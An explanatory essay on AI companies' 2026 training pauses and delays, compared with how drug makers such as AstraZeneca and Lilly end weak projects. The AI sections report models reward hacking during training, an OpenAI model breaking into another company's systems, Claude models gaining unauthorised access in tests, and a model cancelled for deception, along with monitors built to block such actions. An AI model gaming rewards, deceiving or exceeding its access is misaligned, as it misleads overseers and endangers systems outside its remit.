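On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the main training run, for its next model. The run would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes the decision to the company as a whole. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI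 model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress by January was not good enough.

Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. If 100 people spend six weeks on the new work, that is more than eleven person-years of work. Moving staff is a larger sacrifice than an announcement alone, and an outside evaluator with access to staff could check that it happened.

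Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the pause will delay dangerous capabilities by much less than that. Its model gives a median delay of two or three days, which the group believes is slightly too low, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Both claims can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks of sales from a better model while its researchers keep working, so that the run starts in January with better methods and makes up most of the lost time.

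The estimate also leaves out whatever the company achieves in those six weeks. If better security prevents the theft of a dangerous model, the delay will have been worth far more than two or three days. But if the security work would have finished by January anyway, the delay achieves little more than the small effect the forecasters estimated.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The wait targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. It covers the period when the new model would be most useful to the company's own researchers.

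The AI Futures Project expects the wait to have a larger effect than the training delay, provided Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. In that case, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that can fully automate AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. The group estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. It stresses that all these figures are very uncertain.

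In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait for new models hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an extremely capable AI, so the waits would add up to 84 days. That figure probably overstates the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait. Anthropic can also easily drop the rule while it remains an experiment, and the rule applies only to models that Anthropic itself judges to have advanced the frontier.

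Investors did not seem to think the announcement would hurt the company. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. A single day's movement can have many causes, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. But if executives expected investors to punish a delay, as managers of late drug trials may, the rise should make the next delay easier to announce.

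### Pausing a training run midway

A company that cancels a finished model gives up everything the model would have earned, but it has the best evidence about the risk. If it postpones a run that hasn't started, it can use its staff and computers for other work, but it can only guess how dangerous the model would have been. If it stops partway through a run, it has already spent much of the money, still has weak evidence, and may leave its computers idle. If 100,000 chips each cost $2 an hour, leaving them idle costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks.

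After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training, while it strengthened its systems. The pauses came only after the models had broken into another company's computers, so they do not show that OpenAI would stop a run because of a worrying test result.

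OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August, and then let it proceed under new security requirements. OpenAI had called the run "planned" on 18 August, but on 1 September it said it had "restarted" it. If training had begun before the delay, this was the most expensive known pause partway through a run; otherwise, it was more like Anthropic's delay in November.

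Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after seeing signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the task intended. In February, during reinforcement learning, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the tasks.

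This is a good example of ignoring sunk costs, but the decision was easy. The company lost three days of the run, kept the rest and probably ended up with a better product, since customers do not want a model that exploits loopholes in its instructions. It would have been much harder to discard three months of training for a flaw that users would never notice.

In the summer Anthropic paused some of the riskier tasks it uses for reinforcement learning on unreleased models, after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The pause lasted several weeks, while the company built a monitor that could block dangerous actions as they happened. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk tasks still needed human review or a better monitor. Anthropic could remove the suspect tasks and continue with the others, so it did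 not have to stop the whole run.

An earlier effort shows how people can weaken such a gate. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken instructions, and returned them to training only after repairing them. In some cases human reviewers had dismissed the automatic monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers may have been right about most of the warnings, just as a manager can be right that most objections come to nothing. Anthropic says it is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

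An unreleased OpenAI model played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and Forlini reports that OpenAI has since deactivated it. According to OpenAI's timeline, a training run for an experimental model began on 7 May, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thinks the attack happened during training rather than in a test of a finished model. If he is right, OpenAI may have abandoned that model partway through training. But it could equally have finished the experiment before deactivating the model, and a research model has less commercial value than one meant for customers.

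There appears to be no clear public case of a company abandoning a major training run partway because the model looked too dangerous. Such cases may exist, since companies rarely announce their training runs and Anthropic took six months to disclose that it had discarded three days of training in February. They may also be rare for a good reason, since a company can instead pause, return to a checkpoint or finish the model without releasing it. However, if the company finishes an unsafe model, others could still steal it or it could escape the company's control.

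### Why the companies stopped

Public pressure probably played a large part in the summer pauses. They followed a run of security incidents, and in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies called for tools to slow frontier AI development. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a well-known commentator who posts as Roon asked whether the pauses were a success for that statement, and hoped that companies would act before the next disaster instead of after it. Anthropic's November delay came closer to what Roon hoped for because no incident preceded it, though by then the company had spent months calling for an industry-wide slowdown.

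Companies can also gain from looking careful, as Amodei openly acknowledges. Anthropic has long argued that responsible practices attract talented staff, and that rivals copy those practices when they lose candidates. OpenAI also had reason to reassure its researchers, because the head of its safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more would have left without a pause. A reputational motive does not make a delay less real, but it is strongest for decisions that outsiders can see.

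Anthropic's less visible decisions are therefore useful evidence. It did not announce the February rollback at the time. On 14 August it argued publicly that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. By then it had probably already paused some of its riskier training. A company interested only in its image would have announced that pause while OpenAI was winning praise for a similar one. Anthropic disclosed both the rollback and the pause on 31 August, so it may have expected some credit eventually.

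Competition seems to have shortened the pauses more than it prevented them. The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Both leading companies slowed some training that summer, so neither fell as far behind as it might have. OpenAI could not have counted on this, because Anthropic's pause was still secret. Most of the affected work resumed within weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing", not slowdowns they decide on case by case.

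In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the critic Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choices in ways that are hard to see from outside. OpenAI's record in 2026 is similarly mixed. It cancelled a model for deception, which shows that it can stop, but only when it had other models to sell and a better one on the way.

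It would be harder for a company to delay or cancel a finished model if customers wanted it, no successor was due for a year, a rival was about to launch, and the model's risks fell mostly on people outside the company. No company publicly faced all of those conditions at once in 2026.

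## AstraZeneca's change from counting drug candidates to testing them

AI companies have a short public record of stopping models, and most of it dates from 2026. Drug companies have been ending projects for decades, and AstraZeneca has published an unusually frank account of why it kept so many weak ones going. The company had good reason to look into this, since it had spent $38.2 billion on research and development in ten years and launched four new drugs, according to an analysis BioPharma Dive cited in 2014.

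### From candidate to approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that seems to play a part in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, and the company nominates a promising one as a candidate. After tests in cells and animals, the candidate goes through three phases of human trials. In Phase II, researchers look for signs that the drug works in patients, often in a small trial (IIa) and then a larger one (IIb). If the drug passes Phase III, a regulator decides whether to approve it. Getting from the first human trial to approval takes 8–10 years, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025).

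Most drug candidates fail. In one analysis that Schuhmacher and colleagues cite, covering 2011 to 2020, the pass rates were 52% in Phase I, 29% in Phase II and 58% in Phase III, and regulators approved 91% of the drugs that passed all three. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I about an 8% chance of approval.

Drugs that fail late in development cost more than those that fail early. Roland and Baker, in *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, compare two hypothetical companies that each get 10% of their drugs from the start of Phase I to an application for approval. The company that loses most of its drugs early spends $2.9 billion per approved drug, while the one that loses more of them late spends $3.5 billion.

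### What AstraZeneca found in its own records

*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), written by AstraZeneca staff, reviews the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 on small-molecule drugs, the conventional kind that chemists synthesise. Krol (2014) reports in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* that the company had let an exceptional number of drugs through Phase I compared with the rest of the industry, and that a disproportionate number then failed in Phase II.

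In 40% of the projects that closed because the drug did not work, the team said it had lacked clear evidence linking the target to the disease, or a well-tested animal model. Even in Phase IIb, more than 40% of teams reported low confidence in their target. After a drug fails, people may remember being less sure of it than they were, so these figures may overstate the teams' original doubts. Weak targets were only one cause of failure. Safety problems accounted for more than half of the projects AstraZeneca ended, according to *Six decades of evidence*, a paper on why drugs fail.

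Doubtful projects continued because the company judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing. A team did better by advancing anything that met the minimum standard than by spending a year finding out whether it deserved to advance. Roland and Baker list such volume targets among the causes of progression-seeking, or working to move a project through the next gate whatever its merits. A volume target gives a team a reason to continue all its projects, including those that nobody believes in, whereas a champion wants one particular project to continue.

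The harm can be hard to see from inside a company. Many drug companies have separate organisations for early and late development, and Roland and Baker describe how the early one can look excellent by delivering plenty of molecules with good early pass rates. The failures come later and count against the late-development organisation.

Counting drug candidates had encouraged AstraZeneca to develop back-up molecules, which are meant to replace a project's main candidate if it fails. Mene Pangalos, who came from Pfizer in 2010 to run AstraZeneca's early research, said that about half the molecules it was putting into clinical development were back-ups, according to pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*. Often they were minor variations on the main candidate, with no reason to expect them to do better. One project had seven back-ups, and all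 failed because of the same toxic effect in preclinical tests.

Suppose each molecule has a 10% chance of working. If a project has eight molecules that succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 57%. If all eight share the same strengths and flaws, the chance is still 10%. A team judged by how many candidates it produces gets the same credit in both cases, and near-copies are easier to make. Pangalos said that AstraZeneca was among the industry's leaders in the number of candidates it put into trials but among the worst performers in the number it launched.

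### Five questions and a change of culture

In 2011 the company began to assess every project against five questions, which it calls the 5R framework. AstraZeneca (2021) lists them in a brochure as the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. A team has to show that its target is strongly linked to the disease, and that the drug reaches the intended tissue and has the right effect there. According to *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma*, the team also needs clear safety margins and an understanding of secondary risks, such as damage to genes. It must also identify the patients who will benefit most and explain what the drug would offer them that they lack now.

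Krol reports that teams now had to explain how their drug was supposed to affect the disease. The company also encouraged them to look for biomarkers, measurable signs that a drug is having an effect, and for groups of patients more likely to respond. The early portfolio shrank significantly. Precision medicine, which uses tests to match drugs to patients, grew from 10% of the company's pipeline in 2009 to 90% by January 2021.

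*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* adds a sixth factor, the right culture, without which people may not act on the answers. Pangalos described the change as a move from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking", in which the company asked scientists whether they believed a drug would become a distinctive medicine that patients needed. That question alone is a weak check on a drug's champion, who will sincerely answer yes. Dropping the volume targets probably mattered more, because a team no longer lost credit by ending a weak project.

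Pangalos also distrusted sales forecasts. He had seen several companies, including AstraZeneca, make poor decisions after commercial staff told them that aiming a drug at a different disease would make it a $2 billion product. The resulting trial often used the wrong dose or the wrong patients. In the continuation rule, the forecast raised V, the value of success, but the changes made to reach those sales lowered p, the chance of success.

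Truth-seeking can also rescue a project. AstraZeneca had written off olaparib, a cancer drug, but its scientists insisted on another look because they had evidence that it could help patients whose cancer involved a mutation in the BRCA genes. Regulators approved it for ovarian cancer in 2014.

### One project under the old rules and the new

Suppose a molecule reduces inflammation in mice with asthma and has passed Phase I, but nobody has shown that its target matters in human asthma. The molecule has a 5% chance of working. Phase II would cost $40 million, and a drug that works would be worth $500 million after all later costs. Going straight to Phase II therefore loses the company $15 million on average. Under the old rules, the team would still do best by going ahead, because it would have one more molecule in Phase II. Three near-identical back-ups would raise the team's count further.

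Under the new rules, the team cannot answer the question about its target, so it proposes a $3 million study to measure whether the drug changes a marker of inflammation in patients' lungs. One in five molecules like this would pass, including all that would eventually work. A pass raises the chance of success from 5% to 25%, which makes Phase II worth $85 million on average. The chance of a pass is one in five, so the study is worth $17 million, or $14 million after subtracting its cost.

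However, the study ends the project four times out of five, so a team judged by its number of molecules would rather not run it, even with all five questions written down. If the company required the study, the team would have a reason to choose an easy marker or explain away a bad result.

### The rise from 4% to 19%

Between 2005 and 2010, 4% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates made it from nomination to the end of Phase III. The figure for 2012 to 2016 was 19%, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018). Endpoints News' *AstraZeneca’s outgoing R&D chief Mene Pangalos reflects on a 14-year R&D turnaround* reports that the industry average fell from 6% to 4% over that time, while PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) compares the later figure with an average of 6%. By either average, AstraZeneca went from below the industry's rate to at least three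 times it.

Roland and Baker describe two other companies that moved away from weak early candidates and also reported large gains. The companies measured different stretches of development, so their rates are not comparable.

| Company | Stretch of development | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | Candidate nomination to end of Phase III | 4% (2005–2010) | 19% (2012–2016) |
| Pfizer | Start of Phase I to approval | 2% (early 2010s) | About 20% (ten years later) |
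| Lilly | Phase III only | 17% (2005–2010) | 78% (2014–2018) |

AstraZeneca was still quoting 19% in January 2021, and Endpoints News used the same figure when Pangalos was leaving after 14 years. Schuhmacher and colleagues published a more recent, independent comparison that uses a different measure. They counted the drugs that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022, and how many of them American regulators approved. AstraZeneca ranked twelfth, with 17 of its 129 drugs approved, or 13.2%, compared with an average of 14.3%.

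This does not contradict the 19%, because the count leaves out candidates that failed in animals and combines years before and after the reform. AstraZeneca may have been far below the average at first and well above it later. But the ranking is not independent evidence that the company succeeds several times as often as its rivals.

AstraZeneca still has late failures. In July 2026, *Analysis-AstraZeneca ‘magic’ faces rare test after trial failure, share slide* (Fick, 2026) described a setback for the company, whose shares had more than quadrupled in its chief executive's 14 years. In August, AstraZeneca stopped a Phase III trial of volrustomig, a lung cancer drug, after an interim check showed it would probably miss its survival goals (Gardner, 2026, *AstraZeneca scraps Phase 3 trial of new bispecific in lung cancer*). Two cases are too few to change an estimate of the success rate, but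 the second is a useful example of stopping, because the company was counting on volrustomig, among other new drugs, to reach $80 billion in sales.

### How much of the rise the reform explains

The Pharma Letter's *AstraZeneca boasts of quadrupling of R&D productivity at biotech unit* (2018) calls the paper behind the 19% an "in-house authored report". Its authors were AstraZeneca employees and shareholders, and Pangalos, who led the research, was reporting on his own unit. The earlier diagnosis is more believable because it embarrassed the company, although new managers also benefit when their predecessors look bad. That diagnosis appeared in May 2014, while AstraZeneca was fighting off a $117 billion takeover bid from Pfizer and needed shareholders to trust its research. Krol acknowledges that the timing may be a coincidence, since AstraZeneca had completed the review in 2011.

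A company can also raise its success rate without producing more drugs. PharmaTimes points out that the number of molecules the unit was investigating dropped sharply, while the number entering Phase III stayed the same. If a company gets 4 drugs from 100 candidates and later gets 4 from 21, its success rate rises from 4% to 19%. The company saves the cost of 79 candidates, but patients get no more medicines. AstraZeneca may have done somewhat better than this, because Roland and Baker report that its success rates improved in every phase, including Phase III.

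The dates also complicate the comparison. Drug development is so slow that few candidates nominated in 2012 could have finished Phase III by 2016, so the 19% must largely combine the pass rates of different drugs at different stages. Most of the drugs that finished Phase III in those years had entered development before the reform. The five questions could have influenced which of these drugs continued and how the company tested them, but not their original targets. Neither period includes 2011, the year the reform began. If AstraZeneca ended many weak projects that year, neither figure would count those failures, and the surviving projects would raise the later one.

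Bad luck may have lowered the starting success rate. Roland and Baker observe that drug companies typically attempt big reforms only when their results reach a historic low, and that results tend to improve after an unlucky period whatever anyone does. A company with 100 candidates, each with a 6% chance of success, has a 28% chance of four or fewer successes. Luck could explain a recovery from 4% to 6%, but is unlikely to explain a rise to 19%. If another 40 candidates had the same 6% chance, the probability of eight or more successes would be only about 1 in 400.

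Changes in what the company worked on are a more serious rival explanation. Pascal Soriot, who became chief executive in 2012, cut research back to the areas where he thought the company could compete, and success rates differ between diseases. If half of a company's projects are in a field where 3% succeed and half are in one where 15% do, leaving the first field raises its overall rate from 9% to 15%, even if its decisions about individual projects are no better. *Six decades of evidence* lists other changes described alongside the 5R results, including better models of how the body handles a drug and safety tests on miniature human tissues. AstraZeneca had no control group, such as a division that kept the old rules, so the 5R results cannot isolate the contribution of animal testing, which is the paper's concern, or the effect of incentives.

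Stricter questions may also steer a company towards better-established science. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a stronger test. Even a good idea for a new target will often have weak evidence at first. PharmaTimes cites a 2012 paper which found that 24% of the drugs then on the market owed something to chance discoveries. Although AstraZeneca can count the drugs that failed after it approved them for trials, it has no way to know how many of the drugs it stopped would have worked.

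### Better questions or better incentives

AstraZeneca's records contain some evidence that the scientific questions help even without a change in incentives. Of the projects whose target had a known genetic link to the disease, only 27% had failed in Phase II by the time of the review. Of the projects that started Phase IIb with a biomarker for whether the drug was working, only 18% had failed. Changed incentives cannot explain this pattern, because all the projects dated from 2005 to 2010, when the company still rewarded volume. However, some of the trials may still have been running, and the better-supported projects may have had better teams.

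An earlier reform suggests that good criteria are not enough. John Patterson took charge of development in January 2005, after several late-stage drugs had disappointed. In a 2007 Pharm Exec interview, *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*, he described making every late-stage team write down why its drug would be valuable and what the risks were. He then reviewed all 70 or 80 molecules in the portfolio and worked to give each project a key decision point. He wanted the company to be "much more brutal" about quality and to base its decisions on data. The company had already used biomarkers or imaging to make Phase I decisions on six of its last seven cancer drugs.

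Yet the company was also putting more small molecules into development. It had started nine or ten in 2001, and Patterson now expected about 24 a year. Pharmafile's *The Pharmafocus Interview* treated it as encouraging that 14 new molecules had entered Phase I in the first half of 2007, two more than in all of 2006, itself a record year. The 4% success rate comes from the same period as these reforms.

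Patterson's approach may have been better than that figure suggests. Many of the drugs that failed in those years had entered development long before he arrived, and his written cases may have covered targets less thoroughly than the 5R framework did. Still, the company kept filling its pipeline with back-ups even though it had decision points, written risks and a leader who wanted hard choices.

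AstraZeneca's first results after 2011 are consistent with a change in incentives. Krol reports that by 2014 success rates had risen in preclinical work and Phase II, while the inflated rate in Phase I had fallen. Better science alone probably wouldn't make more drugs fail in Phase I, but teams that no longer gained by advancing weak drugs would let more of them fail there. This evidence is weak, because the company said in 2014 that it was too early to show a benefit, and in later figures the success rates improved in every phase.

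An AI company that wrote stricter release criteria but kept promoting people for launching models would resemble AstraZeneca in 2007 more than AstraZeneca after 2011.

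## Separate testing units and rewards for ending drug projects

AstraZeneca tried to change how its project teams judged their own drugs. Eli Lilly, an American drug company, went further by giving some of its molecules to Chorus, a small separate unit whose only job was to find out whether they worked. Other companies kept their project teams in place and rewarded them for ending weak projects. Either approach can prevent companies from continuing with drugs that don't work, but people who get credit for stopping projects may also end drugs that would have worked.

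### How Chorus tested a drug

Lilly set up its Chorus unit in the early 2000s, using a design by Neil Bodick, one of its scientists. According to Longman's 2007 article *Lilly's Chorus Experiment*, the unit worked outside Lilly's laboratories, and its general manager, Michael Clayman, had moved from Lilly's home city, Indianapolis, to Boston. Chorus took each molecule only as far as proof of concept, meaning evidence from small human trials that a drug is likely to work and has no obvious serious side effects. Lilly's main research organisation then decided whether to develop it further.

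Chorus had 24 employees, 15 of them senior scientists. Fifty outside experts advised them on matters such as experimental design, and 75 contractors did most of the manufacturing, toxicology and clinical work. Harvard Business Review's *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (2008) reports that about 80% of the unit's spending went to these outsiders and argues that they brought a more detached view. A unit with so few permanent staff has less need to keep a weak project going to occupy them.

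Elsewhere at Lilly, teams usually assumed that a drug would succeed, so they prepared for large trials and mass production while the first human tests were still under way. Chorus assumed that a new molecule had a 10% chance of reaching the market, and it postponed any work that would not help show whether the drug worked. For its first pain drug, it gave people a liquid every half hour for six hours to imitate a slow-release pill, rather than developing the pill itself. Researchers applied a mildly painful stimulus to 35 healthy volunteers and measured how far the surrounding skin became sensitive. The drug did as well as gabapentin, an existing medicine, and clearly better than a placebo.

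Chorus chose experiments by how much they would change a drug's estimated chance of reaching the market, and it valued a large fall as much as a large rise. Each employee worked on several drugs at once, and nobody could follow a drug into later development. People in an ordinary project team may lose their project if the drug fails, but Chorus employees moved on to the next molecule whatever the result.

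Clayman wanted a positive result to raise a drug's chance of reaching the market from 10% to at least 25%. A test that informative has to fail most drugs. Of 100 molecules with a 10% chance, about ten will reach the market, so no more than about 40 can pass if at least a quarter of those are to succeed. Clayman and colleagues based the percentages on judgement and experience, so they were partly guesswork.

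### X32 and 4AB

Harvard Business Review illustrates the method with two Lilly drugs, which it calls X32 and 4AB. Lilly began work on X32, a treatment for psychosis, in 2001. Three years later, brain scans showed that little of the drug was reaching the central nervous system, probably too little to help patients. The team argued that only a tiny amount was needed and carried on. By 2006, Lilly still did not know whether X32 had any promise, and frustrated managers passed it to Chorus. The unit ran new, small clinical experiments and showed within seven months that the drug had no therapeutic benefit.

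The team's argument had some basis, because some drugs do work at very low concentrations. But an experiment could test it, and the team had not settled the question in the two years after the scans. The comparison between five years and seven months is somewhat unfair to the first team, because Chorus started with everything that team had learned about giving the drug to people.

Lilly had abandoned 4AB, a drug for neurological disorders, before testing it in humans. Similar molecules had affected people's vision at the doses needed for treatment, and Lilly expected 4AB to do the same. Chorus consulted Lilly scientists and outside academics and found a new biomarker that could show whether the drug was working. In several small trials, 4AB caused no visual problems and seemed likely to help patients. Lilly then invested heavily in further tests, and by early 2008 the drug was in late Phase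 II with encouraging preliminary results.

The X32 team had explained away evidence against its drug, and Lilly had stopped 4AB without collecting evidence about the drug itself. In each case, a cheap, direct experiment corrected the mistake. Chorus's pain drug had a history like 4AB's. Lilly had shelved it because a chemically related molecule was toxic, but Chorus found that the pain drug was not.

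Bodick and Robert Armstrong, the Lilly vice president who oversaw Chorus, wrote the article with a third author, and they presumably picked cases that showed the unit at its best. Because they disguised the drugs' names, outsiders can't easily check whether 4AB ever became a medicine.

### Results after five years and after ten

By the end of 2007, Chorus had taken on 19 molecules and completed work on seven, recommending four for full development and ending three. It received a tenth of Lilly's spending on early development but supplied a much larger share of the molecules headed for late Phase II. Harvard Business Review reports that it worked almost twice as fast as usual, at less than a third of the usual cost. *Chorus hits high notes for Lilly* (Armstrong, Drug Discovery News, 2010) reports that by February 2010 Chorus had results on 14 molecules, six of them positive, and had saved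 about $100 million.

These savings are smaller for drugs that succeed, because Lilly still has to do the work that Chorus postponed. The pain drug reached proof of concept in 29 months, compared with Lilly's average of 40, and cost $3.2 million. But Clayman said that Lilly needed another 6 to 12 months to prepare a successful Chorus drug for the large trials that regulators require. That extra work could have reduced the 11 months saved on the pain drug to five, or turned them into a one-month delay. If the drug had failed, Lilly would have kept the whole saving. Chorus's method is therefore much better suited to an industry in which most projects fail than to one with few failures.

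Owens, Raddad and colleagues, who worked at Chorus, reported substantial improvements in time and cost over the unit's first ten years in *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (2015). Schuhmacher, Gassmann and colleagues report in *Open innovation and external sources of innovation* (2018) that 54% of Chorus's drugs succeeded in Phase II, compared with 29% under Lilly's traditional approach, and that the unit was 3 to 10 times as productive.

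A high Phase II pass rate is an odd way to judge a unit that exists to find failures. Chorus could have achieved it by ending weak drugs earlier, which would be a real gain. But its small trials could also have been easier to pass than Lilly's larger ones, in which case more of its drugs would fail later. Only Phase III results can distinguish these explanations, and Clayman had none in 2007. No Chorus drug had yet gone to the regulator for approval.

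Chorus was also too small to transform Lilly. Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder (2016), in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, calculate that Lilly spent $40.2 billion on research and development between 2006 and 2014 and won American approval for four new drugs. This was about $10 billion per drug, the second-highest cost among the 13 companies they compared. Most of that money went to projects that Chorus did not handle, and many of Chorus's molecules would have needed longer than that period to reach the market.

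### Whether Chorus received easier molecules

Lilly did not assign molecules to Chorus at random, so the two success rates may partly reflect differences between the drugs. The early evidence suggests Chorus got the less promising ones. Lilly had already shelved all of the first four molecules, and three of them failed Chorus's tests. According to the 2018 review, Chorus is also better suited to drugs with less proven targets and higher technical risk.

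However, the molecules had to be easy to test. Longman says that Chorus could not do much with a new kind of drug unless a biomarker predicted fairly well whether it would help patients. That ruled out congestive heart failure, where many drugs improve such markers without helping people live longer. The unit also avoided molecules that were hard to manufacture. Armstrong acknowledged that a drug and its target had to allow clear answers from moderate-sized trials. Chorus therefore seems to have received drugs that were less likely to work but quick to test, and any team would look faster and cheaper if its drugs were quick to test.

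The unit's own numbers also don't fit together well. If each of the 14 molecules started with a 10% chance of reaching the market and six passed, at most 23% of those six could be expected to get there. That is just below Clayman's minimum of 25% and well below the 30–40% that Clayman thought typical. The molecules may have been better than Chorus assumed at the start, a pass may have meant less than Chorus believed, or, with only 14 molecules, the gap may be due to luck.

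### What became of the unit

Some of Lilly's other researchers worried that Chorus would slow down successful drugs. Longman suspected they also feared for their jobs, since its 24 people were doing work that usually took many more. Bodick and Clayman discussed turning the unit into a separate company with venture capital firms, but Lilly's chief executive, Sidney Taurel, and other senior leaders refused because they wanted Chorus to influence the rest of the organisation.

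The unit's two top executives later left to found a competitor, Flexion Therapeutics, according to Scrip's *Flexion*. Chorus continued without them and grew. In 2016 it was running 15 projects, with trials in 19 countries and the equivalent of 40 full-time staff. Little public information seems to exist about its results since then.

Similar units elsewhere did not always last. Roche tried one in California in the late 1990s and gave it up. In the mid-2000s, the British company GSK opened a centre that worked with outside partners to bring drugs to proof of concept. GSK closed it in 2012 after 16 partnerships. Neither closure proves that the idea was bad, but a company can easily close a small unit whose staff often tell powerful colleagues that their projects do not work.

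### Rewarding the decision instead of the outcome

Most drug projects never go to a separate unit, so companies have also tried to make ordinary teams more willing to stop. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, think the main obstacles are people's behaviour and company culture, more than a lack of good tests. They propose seven steps:

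1. Admit that progression-seeking has enormous costs. The industry had become very quick at delivering projects that later failed.
2. Stop using the words "success" and "failure" for projects, and treat any good decision as a success, whether it was to continue or to stop.
3. Reward good decisions instead of good outcomes.
4. Tie targets for advancing projects to quality, or drop them, because people game them.
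5. Calculate what else the company could do with a project's money and staff, so that stopping looks like a gain.
6. Tell staff how their early decisions turned out, so they do not repeat mistakes.
7. Explain the new approach and its likely timescale to staff and shareholders, and especially to the financial markets.

The third step matters most for pay and promotion. In the invented asthma example, running the $40 million trial was a bad decision because the drug, worth $500 million if it worked, had only a 5% chance of working. With a 10% chance, the same trial would be worth $10 million on average after its cost, so running it would be a good decision even though it would usually fail. A bonus for successful drugs would pay nothing to nine in ten teams that made the good decision, but would reward one in twenty that made the bad one.

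Rewarding decisions is harder, because managers have to judge what a team knew at the time. They could score the team's forecasts by taking the squared difference between each forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A lower average score is better. A team that believes its drug has a 10% chance of success, and says so, can expect a score of 0.09. If it claims 40% to keep the project going, its expected score doubles to 0.18. If it claims the drug has no chance, its expected score is 0.10, so exaggerating its doubts also makes its score slightly worse.

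The method fails for projects that the company stops, because nobody learns whether the drug would have worked. A team could make pessimistic forecasts, end every project and never get a bad score. Peck and colleagues' sixth step has the same problem. Companies can learn something from rivals' results with similar drugs, or by continuing a few doubtful projects as a check, though that costs money. Chorus's rule against following a drug added to the problem, because scientists who hand over a drug may never hear what happened to it unless the company tells them.

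### Stock options, an award and a cull

In 2007 Merck's research chief, Peter Kim, was promising stock options to scientists who abandoned losing projects, according to McGraw Hill's *Merck's New Cultural Cure* (2007), a reprint of a BusinessWeek article. Kim wanted to reward scientists for accepting failure and moving on, rather than for failing. Options were a sensible choice because they gain value only if the company's share price rises, so a scientist who ended a good drug project to collect them would slightly reduce the options' value. At a company of Merck's size, though, one project would rarely move the share price enough to matter.

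Merck does not appear to have published how many scientists received options or which projects they ended. Scrip's *Did lack of R&D success catch up with Merck's Peter Kim?* describes the publication's December 2012 comparison of four research chiefs' performance, in which Kim came last. That is very weak evidence against the scheme, because a research chief's record depends on far more than one incentive, and Kim's successor at Merck had not done very well in the comparison either.

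Novartis used public recognition to reward people for ending projects. At a leadership retreat in January 2015, its chief executive, Joseph Jimenez, gave the company's first "courage award" to John Hastewell, who led its biologics research centre. Hastewell had ended five years of work on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes (Fierce Biotech's *Novartis chief*). Jimenez thought scientists kept working on many products for far too long, and that making them comfortable with stopping could save hundreds of millions of dollars. Two months later, Novartis sold the abandoned work to Arrowhead Research for $35 million in cash and shares.

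In November 2019 Novartis agreed to pay $9.7 billion for The Medicines Company, mainly to get inclisiran, a cholesterol drug that works by RNA interference. The project that Hastewell ended might never have produced anything comparable, and a company can sensibly let others take the early risks and then buy a drug that succeeds. But Novartis gave its award long before anyone could know whether stopping was right. A company can give such an award for a well-reasoned decision or simply for stopping, and colleagues in the audience may find it hard to tell which.

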